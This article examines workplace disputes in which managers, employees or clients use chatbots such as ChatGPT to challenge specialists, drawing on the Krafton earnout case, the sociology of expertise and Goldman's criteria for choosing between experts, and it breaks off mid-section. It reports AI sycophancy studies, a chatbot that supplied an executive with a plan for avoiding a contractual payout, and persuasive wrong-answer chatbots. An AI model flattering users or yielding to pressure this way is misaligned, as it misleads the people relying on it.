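# AI assistants in workplace disputes over expert authority

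## What these disputes are and who takes part in them

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, anyone has been able to get a fluent answer to a professional question in seconds, and some people use these answers to challenge the specialists they work with or hire. A manager may dispute an accountant's treatment of an expense, or an employee may dispute HR's reading of the leave policy. Clients also challenge their lawyers this way, and patients their doctors. Few researchers have studied who is right more often in these disputes inside companies, or how the resulting decisions change, so much of the answer for workplaces is inferred from medicine and law.

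An anonymous complaint from spring 2025 has all the parts of such a dispute. In *Man Job-Hunts As Boss Relies On ChatGPT For Answers*, the broadcaster NDTV (2025) reported a Reddit post by someone who claimed to be the only accountant at a company with no chief financial officer. According to the post, the chief executive kept saying "ChatGPT says to..." and liked the chatbot because it was fast. The accountant insisted that the answers were inaccurate, asked to hear the questions directly, and had begun looking for another job. NDTV's account gives only the accountant's side, with no example of a wrong answer and no reply from the chief executive. It also does not identify the version of ChatGPT, so readers cannot tell who was right.

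The accountant is the *specialist*, whose training or job makes them the recognised authority on the question in dispute. The chief executive is the *challenger*, a person of any rank from outside the specialist's field who contests the specialist's judgment. The *model output* is the ChatGPT text that the chief executive quoted. The chief executive is also the *decider*, the person with the final say, which probably explains much of the accountant's despair.

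The two of them hold different kinds of authority. *Formal authority* is the right to decide that comes with a position, whatever its holder knows. *Expert authority* is the influence a person has because others accept that they know the subject, and it shrinks when others stop accepting this. Accountants as an occupation also have a *jurisdiction*, a recognised claim to be the ones who handle a certain kind of problem. The accountant who wrote "Just ask me the question" was defending that jurisdiction as well as making a claim about accuracy.

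*Deference* means accepting another's judgment without being able to check the reasons for it. A chief executive who could not read a ledger used to have little choice but to defer to the accountant. The executive can now ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT as well. But someone who cannot check an accountant's reasons usually cannot check a chatbot's either, so in many of these disputes the challenger is deferring to the chatbot instead of the expert.

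### Who decides

When a challenger outranks the specialist, the challenger usually also makes the decision. In the best-documented example, the South Korean games company Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million, plus up to $250 million more if later revenue was high enough (an earnout). By mid-2025, Krafton's projections pointed to a payout of about $192 million in the base case. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026) reports that Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, then consulted a chatbot after the company's legal team had warned him that dismissing the studio's leaders "for cause" would not cancel the earnout and would bring legal and reputational risk.

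Gioino (2026), in *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying*, identifies the chatbot as ChatGPT and names Maria Park, the head of corporate development, as the person who gave the warning. ChatGPT first replied that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel", which was close to the staff's view. Kim kept pressing and got a staged plan for taking over the studio. Krafton followed most of it and dismissed the studio's three leaders on July 1, 2025. On March 16, 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that Krafton had breached the contract. The judge reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the earnout period by 258 days.

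Nobody on Kim's staff could stop the plan, and the court could only undo parts of it more than eight months later. The case is good evidence that executives sometimes overrule their lawyers with a chatbot's help, but it is poor evidence of how often this goes wrong, because there is no court opinion when the executive turns out to be right.

A colleague or subordinate who brings a chatbot's answer to a dispute cannot impose it and has to persuade someone. In *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026), Brian Elliott, who co-led a survey for the research firm Charter, describes a chief financial officer who puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and quizzes her on it. Neither outranks the other, so if they cannot agree, the chief executive or whoever controls the budget decides. An employee who disputes an HR ruling is in a weaker position, because HR or management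 usually decides first and the employee can only appeal, through a grievance procedure or in court. Some executives and some employees trust AI over their colleagues. Executives in Charter's survey were more than twice as likely as workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague. *Human Resources Director* (2026), in *AI is starting to outrank managers as workers' first stop for advice*, reported a finding by the software company ELMO that one in seven employees trust AI over colleagues.

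When a specialist disagrees with a client or patient, each side can block what the other proposes. A client can reject the advice or hire someone else, and a patient can refuse a treatment, but neither can make the specialist act. An accountant can decline to sign a tax return, and a doctor can decline to write a prescription. A dispute that neither side will drop tends to end the relationship.

Lawyers already complain about the legal advice clients get from chatbots. In Axios' *AI legal advice is driving lawyers bananas*, Dave Jochnowitz, a partner at Outten & Golden, describes ChatGPT's message to clients as "You got a killer case". Another lawyer said that the mismatch between the chatbot's advice and the lawyer's makes clients stop believing their own counsel. These are the impressions of people with fees at stake, who are more likely to remember a client whose chatbot gave a bad answer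 than one whose chatbot agreed with them.

The figures from accounting have a similar weakness. TaxDome, which sells software to accounting firms, reported that 74% of clients who use AI have fact-checked their accountant's work with it or would consider doing so, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Many AI-Adopting Clients Would Use AI to Fact-Check Their Accountant's Work*. The figure doesn't separate the two groups. Dext, another software vendor, found that 76% of accountants and bookkeepers saw more clients turning to public AI tools for advice during 2025, as reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *Are Businesses Losing Money by Using ChatGPT-Style Tax and Financial Advice?*. That shows growing use, but not how many disputes followed or who won them.

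### What goes into a chatbot's answer

The software behind ChatGPT and its rivals is a *large language model* (LLM), a kind of AI that produces text in answer to a prompt. The prompt is what the user types or pastes in, plus standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot and, in some products, notes from earlier conversations. A model may reproduce the tax rules correctly but lack the fact that the company changed its accounting year in March, unless someone supplies it or connects the model to the company's records. Paul Lodder of Dext made this point about general-purpose chatbots in CPA Practice Advisor. Dext sells an alternative to them, but the point is sound. Someone who uses a chatbot to challenge a specialist therefore has to know which local facts matter, and that knowledge is a good part of what the specialist is paid for.

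The information a user supplies can change the answer a great deal. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes how models revise their responses when the prompt includes new information. When a claim from an apparently reliable source contradicted the user's stated belief, the models followed the source more often than the user. If this carries over to workplaces, we can infer that a chief executive who pastes in the accountant's memo and the text of the rule should often get a different reply from one who types only a complaint.

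Models can also invent details, such as a court case that does not exist. These errors, usually called hallucinations, mislead specialists too. The Delaware Courts (2026) published a letter decision on July 1 in a case where the plaintiffs' lawyers had used a generative AI tool to revise a brief without verifying its citations. A layperson, unlike a lawyer, may not know how to look up a case.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user regardless of the facts. In one example from *Beacon* (2025), a test of models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, a user disagrees with their boss about a project and asks how to ignore the boss's directions discreetly. The principled answer warns of the consequences and suggests putting the alternative plan to the boss with evidence. The model chose the sycophantic answer, which begins by agreeing that managers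 are sometimes wrong.

Newer models still do this, at least in personal quarrels. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) took 1,000 conflicts from ELEPHANT, an existing test set that pairs posts from a Reddit forum with versions told from the other person's side. They counted how often a model cleared both narrators of blame, which is inconsistent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 43% of the conflicts in its consumer app and in 82.3% through the developer interface, which programmers use to send prompts directly. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24 percentage points higher in the app than through the developer interface.

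Klem and Peters found that ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were each more sycophantic in the app than through the developer interface, on all four kinds of flattery and softening they measured. This matters because most researchers test through the developer interface, while a chief executive is probably using the app. However, the conflicts they tested were about friends and family, and they warn that the pattern may not hold for factual questions. The 43% figure therefore can't be taken as the rate at which chatbots side with both the manager and the accountant.

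In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied leading models available by October 2025. They found that even brief exchanges with a sycophantic model left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. People also trusted the sycophantic models more. A challenger may therefore approach the specialist with more confidence than the assistant's answer deserves and no sign that anything went wrong.

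### Three questions about accuracy

Arguments about AI and specialists often run together three things that researchers have to measure separately:

- Is the model accurate alone, when someone gives it a complete and well-worded question?
- Is a layperson accurate after using it?
- Is that layperson right in the cases where a specialist disagrees?

A good score on the first does not guarantee a good score on the second, because the layperson has to describe the problem, read the reply and decide whether to believe it. In the Krafton dispute, for example, ChatGPT's first reply about the earnout was sensible, but Kim did not accept it, asked again, and acted on its later replies. *Overreliance* means following wrong advice that one would have done better to reject, and it can happen even after a person has seen the better answer.

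The third question concerns *accuracy in disagreements*, meaning how often a party is right when the two sides disagree. This can differ greatly from overall accuracy. Suppose a specialist and a layperson with a chatbot each answer the same 100 questions, and the specialist gets 90 right and the layperson 80. Both are right on 75 and give the same wrong answer on 5. They disagree on the other 20, of which the specialist gets 15 right and the layperson 5. The layperson is therefore right in only 25% of disagreements, despite answering 80% of all the questions correctly.

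Most published tests measure the model alone, and some measure the layperson. Someone deciding between a chatbot's answer and an accountant's memo needs the third number, which is the hardest to find.

### Why the date of the model matters

The accountant's complaint concerned ChatGPT as it was in April 2025, and many published studies tested models from 2024. The models of December 2026 are much stronger.

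Several audits have measured the delay between a model's release and the publication of research that tests it. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 evaluations of language models. In those published in 2026, the newest model tested was typically 531 days old, and 97% of the papers for which a successor could be identified came out after the successor's release. The delay is longer for randomised trials, the strongest kind of medical evidence. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier. Only half of the trials that named a model specified the version. The paper also found that 62% of the trials had picked a model family that its developer no longer updates, so slow research is not the main reason for the delay.

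Publication delay is one reason studies lag behind current AI models. Another is that researchers often test a model weaker than the best one available at the time. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers and put the typical shortfall at about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on an index of general capability. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of testing, yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. An abstract's claim that "AI fails at diagnosis" may therefore be based on a test of a small, cheap model with its reasoning mode switched off.

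Gringras and Salahshoor point out that an old result can still hold. Whether it does depends on which of the three accuracy questions it answers. A stronger model should do better alone, but it is less certain that the person using it will also do better, because a chief executive can still forget to give a newer model relevant information. The sections below therefore name the model tested for each result, or state that the source does not name one.

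## Where the authority of specialists comes from and how outsiders have contested it

A company accountant's ruling on an expense usually stands, and most people would attribute that to the accountant's knowledge. Sociologists of work add that accountants, as an occupation, competed for the right to answer such questions and won it. If authority comes only from knowledge, a manager who gets the same knowledge from ChatGPT can contest the ruling on equal terms. If it also comes from law, custom and position, accountants may keep their authority after others can answer the same questions, or lose it even though their answers are still right.

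### How occupations come to own problems

The American sociologist Andrew Abbott set out the best-known version of this argument in *The System of Professions* (1988). Abbott treated the professions as one system in which each keeps control of its work at its neighbours' expense, so a gain for psychiatrists may be a loss for the clergy. An occupation gains control of a kind of problem by persuading others that its knowledge allows it to "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it" (Abbott, quoted in *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people). Abbott called these steps diagnosis, inference and treatment.

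Suppose a director takes a partner along on a business trip. The accountant makes a diagnosis by collecting only the relevant facts (who went, what the meetings were, who paid), a step Abbott called colligation, and then naming the kind of expense. The accountant uses inference when the category does not determine what to do, for instance because the hotel charged one price for a room that two people used. The treatment is the entry in the books, which may charge part of the bill to the director.

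Abbott thought that the safety of a profession's jurisdiction depends largely on how much inference its work requires, and that a moderate amount is safest. If the facts point straight to the answer, others can learn the routine and take the work over. But outsiders start to suspect guesswork when every case calls for so much judgment that specialists cannot explain how they got from the facts to the answer.

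Generative AI seems to reach into that middle ground. *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* (Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues, 2026) points out that it appears able to interpret and advise, and that laypeople find it easy enough to use for professional purposes such as legal advice. The article is a research agenda, so it raises this possibility without measuring it. A layperson who decides which facts to put in the prompt is doing what Abbott calls colligation, often without noticing that it is a step.

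Occupations claim authority over work before legislatures and courts, before the public, and in the workplace. Abbott observed that the boundaries between occupations are much less clear in the workplace than in law. The law may allow only a qualified auditor to sign off a company's accounts, but a payroll clerk who has sat beside the accountant for ten years may answer half of the office's tax questions. Abbott used the term *workplace assimilation* for the way people learn a craft version of another profession's knowledge on the job.

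Johannessen (2018), in *Workplace assimilation and professional jurisdiction*, observed how nurses at an emergency primary care clinic in Norway learned to blur the line between nursing and medicine. They learned by doing work like a doctor's, talking with colleagues, comparing their own assessments with those the doctors had entered in the patient record, and using medical reference works. A nurse using a reference work is probably a close precedent for a colleague using ChatGPT. But the nurses could also see what doctors had concluded about patient after patient, while a manager who asks ChatGPT about one expense gets no such feedback. Johannessen studied how the nurses came to cross the line, not how often they were right.

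Competition between professions can end with one in full control, with one subordinate to another, or with the work divided by task or type of client. An occupation can also settle for giving advice, the usual role of in-house lawyers, including Krafton's.

Abbott wrote about competition between occupations, but a chief executive who uses a chatbot to challenge an accountant is not trying to become one. Davina Allen's thesis *The Shape of General Hospital Nursing* (1996) criticizes Abbott for leaving out work that people do outside the professions, such as a housewife's care for the sick, and for neglecting power. Dominant ideas in a society can devalue the skills of some groups, including women, however good their claims are. Both omissions matter when the challenger belongs to no competing occupation and may also be the specialist's boss.

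Allen draws on Anselm Strauss, who studied two American psychiatric hospitals with colleagues between 1958 and 1962 and described their social order as something that staff continually renegotiate. Strauss later listed conditions that shape such bargaining, including the balance of power, whether the parties will meet again, how much others can see, and whether either side has an alternative to negotiating. One inference from this list, though not a finding, is that an in-house accountant who argues in private with the same chief executive every month is in a weaker position than an outside auditor who can resign, even if both know the same rules.

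### What a person needs in order to count as an expert

Winning jurisdiction over a subject is different from knowing it. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists of science at Cardiff University, wanted a definition of expertise that does not depend on titles. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they describe *contributory expertise* as the ability to do the work of a field, such as preparing accounts or building a gravitational-wave detector. *Interactional expertise* is the ability to talk competently with the people who do that work, without being able to do it oneself. A good specialist journalist may have interactional expertise.

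According to Collins and Evans, people acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time in conversation with practitioners. Someone who only reads the field's papers gets "primary source knowledge". It can feel like expertise, but the reader cannot tell which papers the specialists take seriously.

The best-known evidence that someone can learn to talk physics without doing it comes from a test of Collins, who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades. He and a real physicist answered technical questions, and other physicists tried to tell them apart. In the trial that *Nature* reported in 2006, seven of the nine judges could not decide and the other two took Collins for the physicist. So at least one person has learned to do this, though it took a large part of his career.

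Language models pose a problem for Collins and Evans's claim that language is enough for interactional expertise, because the models have learned mostly from language. Collins's answer is that much of the important talk, for example about whose results to doubt and which paper to ignore, happens face to face and never reaches the internet. The disagreement is therefore about how much of that talk is written down. Probably a good deal of it is in tax or employment law, where guidance, rulings and long forum threads are public. Much less is written down in the accounts department of a single company, where the dispute may depend on why last year's auditor objected to a contract.

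Users do not acquire whatever expertise the model has by reading its answer aloud. The chief executive in NDTV's report could quote ChatGPT, but to respond to the accountant's reply, the executive would have to type the accountant's point into the chatbot and hope to have understood it. Someone with interactional expertise can continue the conversation without consulting the chatbot.

In *For a Sociology of Expertise* (2013), Gil Eyal, a sociologist at Columbia University, separates experts, the people who claim a jurisdiction, from expertise, the whole network of people, tools, concepts and arrangements needed to get a task done. The article's example is autism. As American institutions for intellectually disabled children emptied, parents, psychologists and therapists built a new network around children who lived at home. Parents filled in diagnostic checklists and helped carry out the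 therapy. They became part of the expertise on autism, although few became experts in the older sense.

*Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* draws a similar contrast, taken from the researchers Pakarinen and Huising. Expertise can be seen either as a bounded substance that someone can write down and move elsewhere, or as something that exists in the relations between people at work. A chatbot can supply the part that people have written down. When a manager uses ChatGPT, Eyal would ask whether the manager, the chatbot, the ledger and the accountant together close the books correctly, not whether the manager now counts as an accountant. This is a sensible way to judge an office over a year, but it is little help when the manager and the accountant disagree and someone has to choose between them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's tests for choosing between experts address that problem.

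### Two disputes in which laypeople were right

In the late 1980s American AIDS activists challenged the way researchers tested drugs, as Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996). To get a clean comparison, trials often gave some patients a placebo, barred participants from taking other medicines and excluded people with abnormal laboratory results. The activists, many of them from the group ACT UP, objected that this was both cruel and bad science. Desperate patients shared pills, had them analysed to check for placebos, and hid the other drugs they were taking, so the comparison was not clean. A trial that admitted ordinary patients on their ordinary medicines would also tell doctors more about the people they would go on to treat. Several leading biostatisticians came to agree, and from 1990 activists had seats on the committees of the government's AIDS trials network.

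Few of these activists started with scientific training. They learned the vocabulary from papers, conferences and sympathetic insiders such as Iris Long, a chemist who had worked in the pharmaceutical industry. They also learned by arguing repeatedly with researchers, who corrected them. Many activists were trial participants or had friends who were, so they knew how participants behaved. Researchers had a practical reason to listen, because trials need volunteers.

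The activists were wrong about some things. They had pressed regulators to release drugs sooner, but within a few years some concluded that early approval left patients not knowing whether the drugs worked. In 1994 one group asked the US Food and Drug Administration to require a larger trial of saquinavir before approving it.

Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992) and later articles discuss sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from Chernobyl on their hills. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there and told farmers to expect the ban to last about three weeks, but the last restrictions did not end until 2012. Scientists had based their forecast on clay soils, which bind caesium and keep it out of the grass, but much of the Cumbrian upland is acidic peat, where plants keep absorbing it.

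The farmers understood sheep, although they did not know the chemistry of caesium. When officials suggested feeding the animals straw instead of contaminated grass, farmers pointed out that hill sheep would not eat straw. When scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether bentonite, a clay mineral, would reduce contamination, farmers warned that animals used to roaming would lose condition in pens and spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

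Collins and Evans say it is a mistake to call these farmers laypeople. In their terms, the farmers had contributory expertise in hill farming without a certificate, while the AIDS activists had acquired interactional expertise in trial science. Wynne objected that this takes for granted which question was in dispute. Officials were asking how long caesium would stay in the sheep, and the farmers were also asking how a hill farm could survive a ban in the season when it sells its lambs.

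A chatbot can give a newcomer in minutes the vocabulary that the activists spent months learning, and it could help someone like the farmers put a practical objection into terms a scientist would recognise. At work, a warehouse supervisor who knows how the night shifts really run might use it to show HR that a schedule breaks the rules on rest periods. But it can't supply the supervisor's knowledge of the night shifts, or the experience of arguing for years with people who know the subject and have no wish to please. A chatbot therefore looks most useful to a challenger who already knows something the specialist doesn't. This is an inference from two cases, both famous because the outsiders turned out to be right.

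Thabo Mbeki, as president of South Africa, was an outsider who challenged medical specialists and was wrong. In 1999 he told parliament that the AIDS drug AZT was dangerously toxic and referred members to the scientific literature on the internet. Martin Weinel (2007), in *Primary Source Knowledge and Technical Decision-Making*, uses the episode to show what can go wrong when someone reads papers without knowing how specialists regard them. Chigwedere and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, estimate that more than 330,000 lives were lost because the government delayed providing AIDS drugs.

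Mbeki also had formal authority, which the activists and the farmers lacked. They had to convince sceptical specialists before anything changed. That requirement filters out many bad arguments, but a president or a chief executive can skip it.

### A test of ChatGPT on fringe physics

Collins has since applied these ideas to chatbots. In November 2025, Collins, Grote and colleagues built two custom versions of ChatGPT 5.1 for *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026). Two physicists on the team chose twenty papers from viXra, an online archive of work outside the scientific mainstream. Ten were on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. The team uploaded the papers and told the chatbots to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that led back to viXra.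 Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject, and the team did not have to retrain the model.

The physicists then compared how ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 and the custom versions answered eleven questions, marking each answer out of ten. The ordinary version scored between 6 and 10, and the custom versions between 0 and 2. One question was whether the fine-structure constant can be derived from the most efficient way of packing objects together. Ordinary ChatGPT replied that there was no theoretical basis for this, and the two physicists gave it a 7 and an 8. The custom version replied that the constant could be derived this way, and both gave it zero.

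Collins and colleagues argue that knowing what not to read is part of a scientist's expertise. Scientists learn this from each other in person. A language model has had no such contact, so its output follows whatever dominates its sources.

Much of the result follows from the instructions, however. A chatbot told to trust ten papers and disregard the rest of physics will repeat those papers, and a dutiful new research assistant might do the same. The physicists set the questions and marked the answers themselves. No laypeople took part, so the claim that lay readers would be fooled rests mainly on the team's report that its own non-physicists could not have spotted the difference without help. The marks for the ordinary version also count against the paper's gloomy title, because a member of the public who put these questions to ChatGPT 5.1 would have got mostly correct answers. Collins and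 colleagues attribute this to the dominance of mainstream science on the internet.

A less formal trial in the same paper is closer to an office dispute. The team asked several unnamed chatbots to write up a supposed discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses paired with a neutron star of 10. A neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the chatbots noticed the error. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy system. A manager who builds a false assumption into a question likewise risks the chatbot not catching it. However, the team asked for a write-up rather than a check, and newer models may do better.

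Some workplace AI assistants resemble the custom chatbots in that the company gives them selected documents and standing instructions. An employee who uses one to dispute a leave ruling may therefore be relying on a tool that HR set up, and cannot easily see what HR left out. This too is an inference, because Collins and colleagues tested only physics.

### What a better-informed boss does to a specialist's effort

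The disputes so far are about who is right at a given moment, but a superior's power to overrule a specialist also affects how hard the specialist works to be right next time. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modeled this in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which contrasts formal authority with *real authority*, or effective control over decisions. A superior who knows little about the options does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, as long as their interests do not clash too badly. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

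In the model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects or none. At the start neither can tell the projects apart, and some would turn out very badly, so neither wants to pick blindly. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. The superior learns the value of every project with probability *E*, the subordinate does so with probability *e*, and each otherwise learns nothing. An informed superior picks their own favourite project. If only the subordinate is informed, the superior approves the subordinate's favourite, which is worth *b* to the subordinate. On average, the superior gets a fraction α of the best available result from it. The closer their interests, the closer α is to 1.

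The subordinate's effort makes a difference only when the superior is uninformed, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. The subordinate therefore keeps adding effort until the cost of a little more equals (1 − *E*)*b*. For a worked example, let *b* be 0.9 and let the cost of being informed with probability *e* be *e*²/2, so that the marginal cost is simply *e*. Then

*e* = 0.9(1 − *E*).

Now suppose that a new source of information raises the superior's chance of being informed from 0.2 to 0.7. The subordinate's chance falls from 0.72 to 0.27. The chance that neither of them is informed was 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224, and it becomes 0.3 × 0.73 = 0.219. The company has a much better-informed boss and is almost exactly as likely as before to have someone who knows the answer. Halfway there it is worse off:

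| Superior's chance of being informed (*E*) | Subordinate's chance (*e*) | Chance that at least one is informed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.776 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.722 |
| 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.781 |

The superior may still gain, because an informed superior gets the best project rather than the subordinate's favourite. The superior's expected result, before subtracting effort, rises from 55% to 75% of the maximum if α is 0.6, but only from 77.6% to 78.1% if α is 1. A chief executive and an accountant who both want a correct tax return are close to α = 1, so the executive gains almost nothing in this example.

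In Aghion and Tirole's model, anyone who finds something out learns the truth. Chatbots are sometimes wrong, so what follows is an illustration that extends their model and not a result of theirs. Keep α at 1. In 20% of cases the superior knows the right answer unaided. In another 50% the superior gets an answer from a chatbot, believes it and overrules the specialist, and the answer is right with probability *q*. In the remaining 30% the superior relies on the specialist, who is now informed only 27% of the time. The chance of a right decision is

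0.2 + 0.5*q* + 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.281 + 0.5*q*.

With a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, this comes to 0.681, well below the company's 0.776 without it. The chatbot would have to be right 99% of the time for the company to do as well as before. If the specialist had kept working as hard, 72% would have been enough, so most of the drop comes from the specialist's reduced effort. The calculation also counts a wrong decision as no worse than no decision, which favors the chatbot.

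Real offices differ from the illustration in ways that mostly help. A careful superior would hear the specialist out before overruling. An accountant has reasons to find out the answer besides getting a favourite project approved, such as pride, a licence to protect and fear of signing something false. Specialists also use AI. If it halves their marginal effort of finding out, *e* doubles to 0.54 when *E* is 0.7, and with the same 80% chatbot the chance of a right decision recovers to 0.762. How far real specialists cut back is unknown, because reports of managers who overrule staff after asking a chatbot can be used to estimate *E* roughly, but not *e*.

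Aghion and Tirole suggest that one way to restore a subordinate's initiative is to give them the decision, so that nobody can overrule them. They add that a superior who is already very well informed should keep the decision, because the subordinate's initiative then matters little. This advice is sound if the superior's information is correct, but a chief executive who only feels well informed after an hour with a chatbot would also follow it and keep decisions that belong with the accountant.

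A specialist who expects to lose control may hold back information as well as effort. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate whose background knowledge would make it easier for a superior to investigate a decision. When the two have sufficiently different interests, the subordinate benefits from withholding that knowledge, because a better-informed superior will overrule more often. In an office, this knowledge is often the local detail that a chatbot lacks, so a boss who uses a chatbot to overrule an accountant may find it harder to get the facts needed for a useful answer from the chatbot next time.

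Getting such knowledge out of specialists is hard even when nobody is trying to overrule them. For *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran did four years of fieldwork at a large fashion company. They compared two projects in which the same AI developers tried to learn how supply-chain, shop and finance experts worked, without formal authority over them. The developers did better when it was clear whose job the task was, the task was central to that job, and people did it in much the same way. Narayanan and colleagues also note, from earlier research, that experts may withhold what they know for fear of losing power or their jobs, and that some cannot put it into words. A manager trying to win an argument with the accountant would probably get less help than these developers, who wanted to build tools for the experts' work.

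## How to tell who is right when a layperson and a specialist disagree

A chief executive who cannot check the accountant's reasons or the chatbot's still has to decide what goes into the books. Philosophers have written about this problem for decades, mostly with doctors and scientists in mind. Their tests can help with a single dispute, and simple probability shows how often each side should be right over many.

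The philosopher John Hardwig noted in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people can check little of what they believe for themselves. Most people, for example, believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having seen the evidence. Hardwig argued that such beliefs can still be rational, because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to hold them. He concluded that laypeople should normally defer to specialists, and that patients should not diagnose themselves, even after reading up on an illness.

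Hardwig let laypeople object, and he accepted that an objection might be devastating. But he thought that only someone with the specialist's training could tell whether it was, so the layperson "must allow the expert to dispose of" it. A manager could raise a chatbot's objection with the accountant, but would then have to accept the accountant's verdict, which makes the accountant a judge in their own case. Hardwig saw this danger and made exceptions for specialists who have a stake in the outcome, lie, refuse to admit a mistake or cover for colleagues.

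Specialists depend on other people too. Hardwig gives the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. A company accountant likewise relies on tax software and on other people's ledger entries. A layperson who challenges a specialist may therefore rely on a source they cannot check, provided they have good reasons to rely on it.

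Hardwig advised laypeople who cannot rank disagreeing experts to suspend judgment or, failing that, to choose on admittedly nonrational grounds. That is little help to someone who has to choose between an accountant's memo and a chatbot's answer.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman was hopeful that a novice with no usable opinions about a subject could still choose between two people who both claim to know it. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by other experts (including credentials), interests and biases, and track records. Goldman wrote about human experts, but a chatbot can take the place of one of the two.

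A layperson can rarely judge a specialist's argument directly, because so much of it is what Goldman called *esoteric*, meaning that only people in the field can check it. He called a statement *exoteric* if outsiders can check it too. To a sales director, "this lease counts as a liability" is esoteric, while "this lease runs until 2029" is exoteric. The director can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other never does, which is some sign that the first side knows more. Goldman thought quick and smooth replies were a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

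Chatbots make it harder to tell who is right, because they can produce a fluent rebuttal in seconds for whichever side asks. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an LLM that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. Arguing for the truth made the LLM more persuasive only when the person had been very confident of their own answer beforehand. Flattery was the strategy most associated with persuading people.

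A chatbot can make some specialist claims easier for a layperson to check. For example, a sales director can ask which paragraph of the accounting standard covers leases and then read it. This works best when the rule is public and short, but the director may still miss another paragraph that overrides it.

Goldman treated credentials as a kind of agreement, because earlier experts had examined the accountant and were satisfied. Models instead have test scores, which measure how well a model answers complete questions, not how well a manager describes an expense to it. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) suggest other grounds for trust, including demonstrable competence and claims that people can test. They work at Google, which sells such models. Their proposal is for future systems, and it doesn't give managers a certificate they could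 ask to see today.

A novice can often find out about a specialist's interests more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In workplace disputes, an HR officer works for the employer whose ruling the employee is disputing, and a lawyer may earn more from a longer case. A chatbot has the advantage of earning no fee that depends on its answer.

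An AI assistant is biased toward the person typing. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) asked 14 open-weight models factual questions, sometimes adding a user's opinion. Every model did best when the opinion was right and worst when it was wrong. Wrong opinions did the most damage when worded as "we think", which cut accuracy to 28%, 29 points below the score with no opinion. The questions had one-phrase answers, so these figures don't carry over to a dispute about leave. Still, a decider should treat an answer the challenger obtained a little like a report from a consultant the challenger hired. Unlike with a consultant, the decider can easily ask the question again in different words.

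Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. A novice who cannot judge an answer today may be able to judge it later. In Goldman's example, only astronomers can now assess an eclipse forecast for Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone in the street there will be able to on the day. Similarly, an accountant who warned in March that the tax office would reject a deduction may have proof by November.

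Many answers at work are never tested, because nobody audits the return or the employee never sues. Jones and colleagues found that when people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them more often, 48% of the time compared with 38%. A chief executive who has used ChatGPT happily for a year may therefore have learned very little about its accuracy on tax. The developer may also have replaced the model during that year, while the accountant is still the same person. A company that wants a track record could write down the assistant's and the specialist's answers before the outcome is known and check them against it later.

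### Why ten people quoting one model are not ten witnesses

Suppose ten colleagues side with a manager against the accountant, and all ten cite ChatGPT. Goldman used Bayes' rule to show why the number of supporters can be weak evidence for a claim. The rule measures the strength of evidence by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

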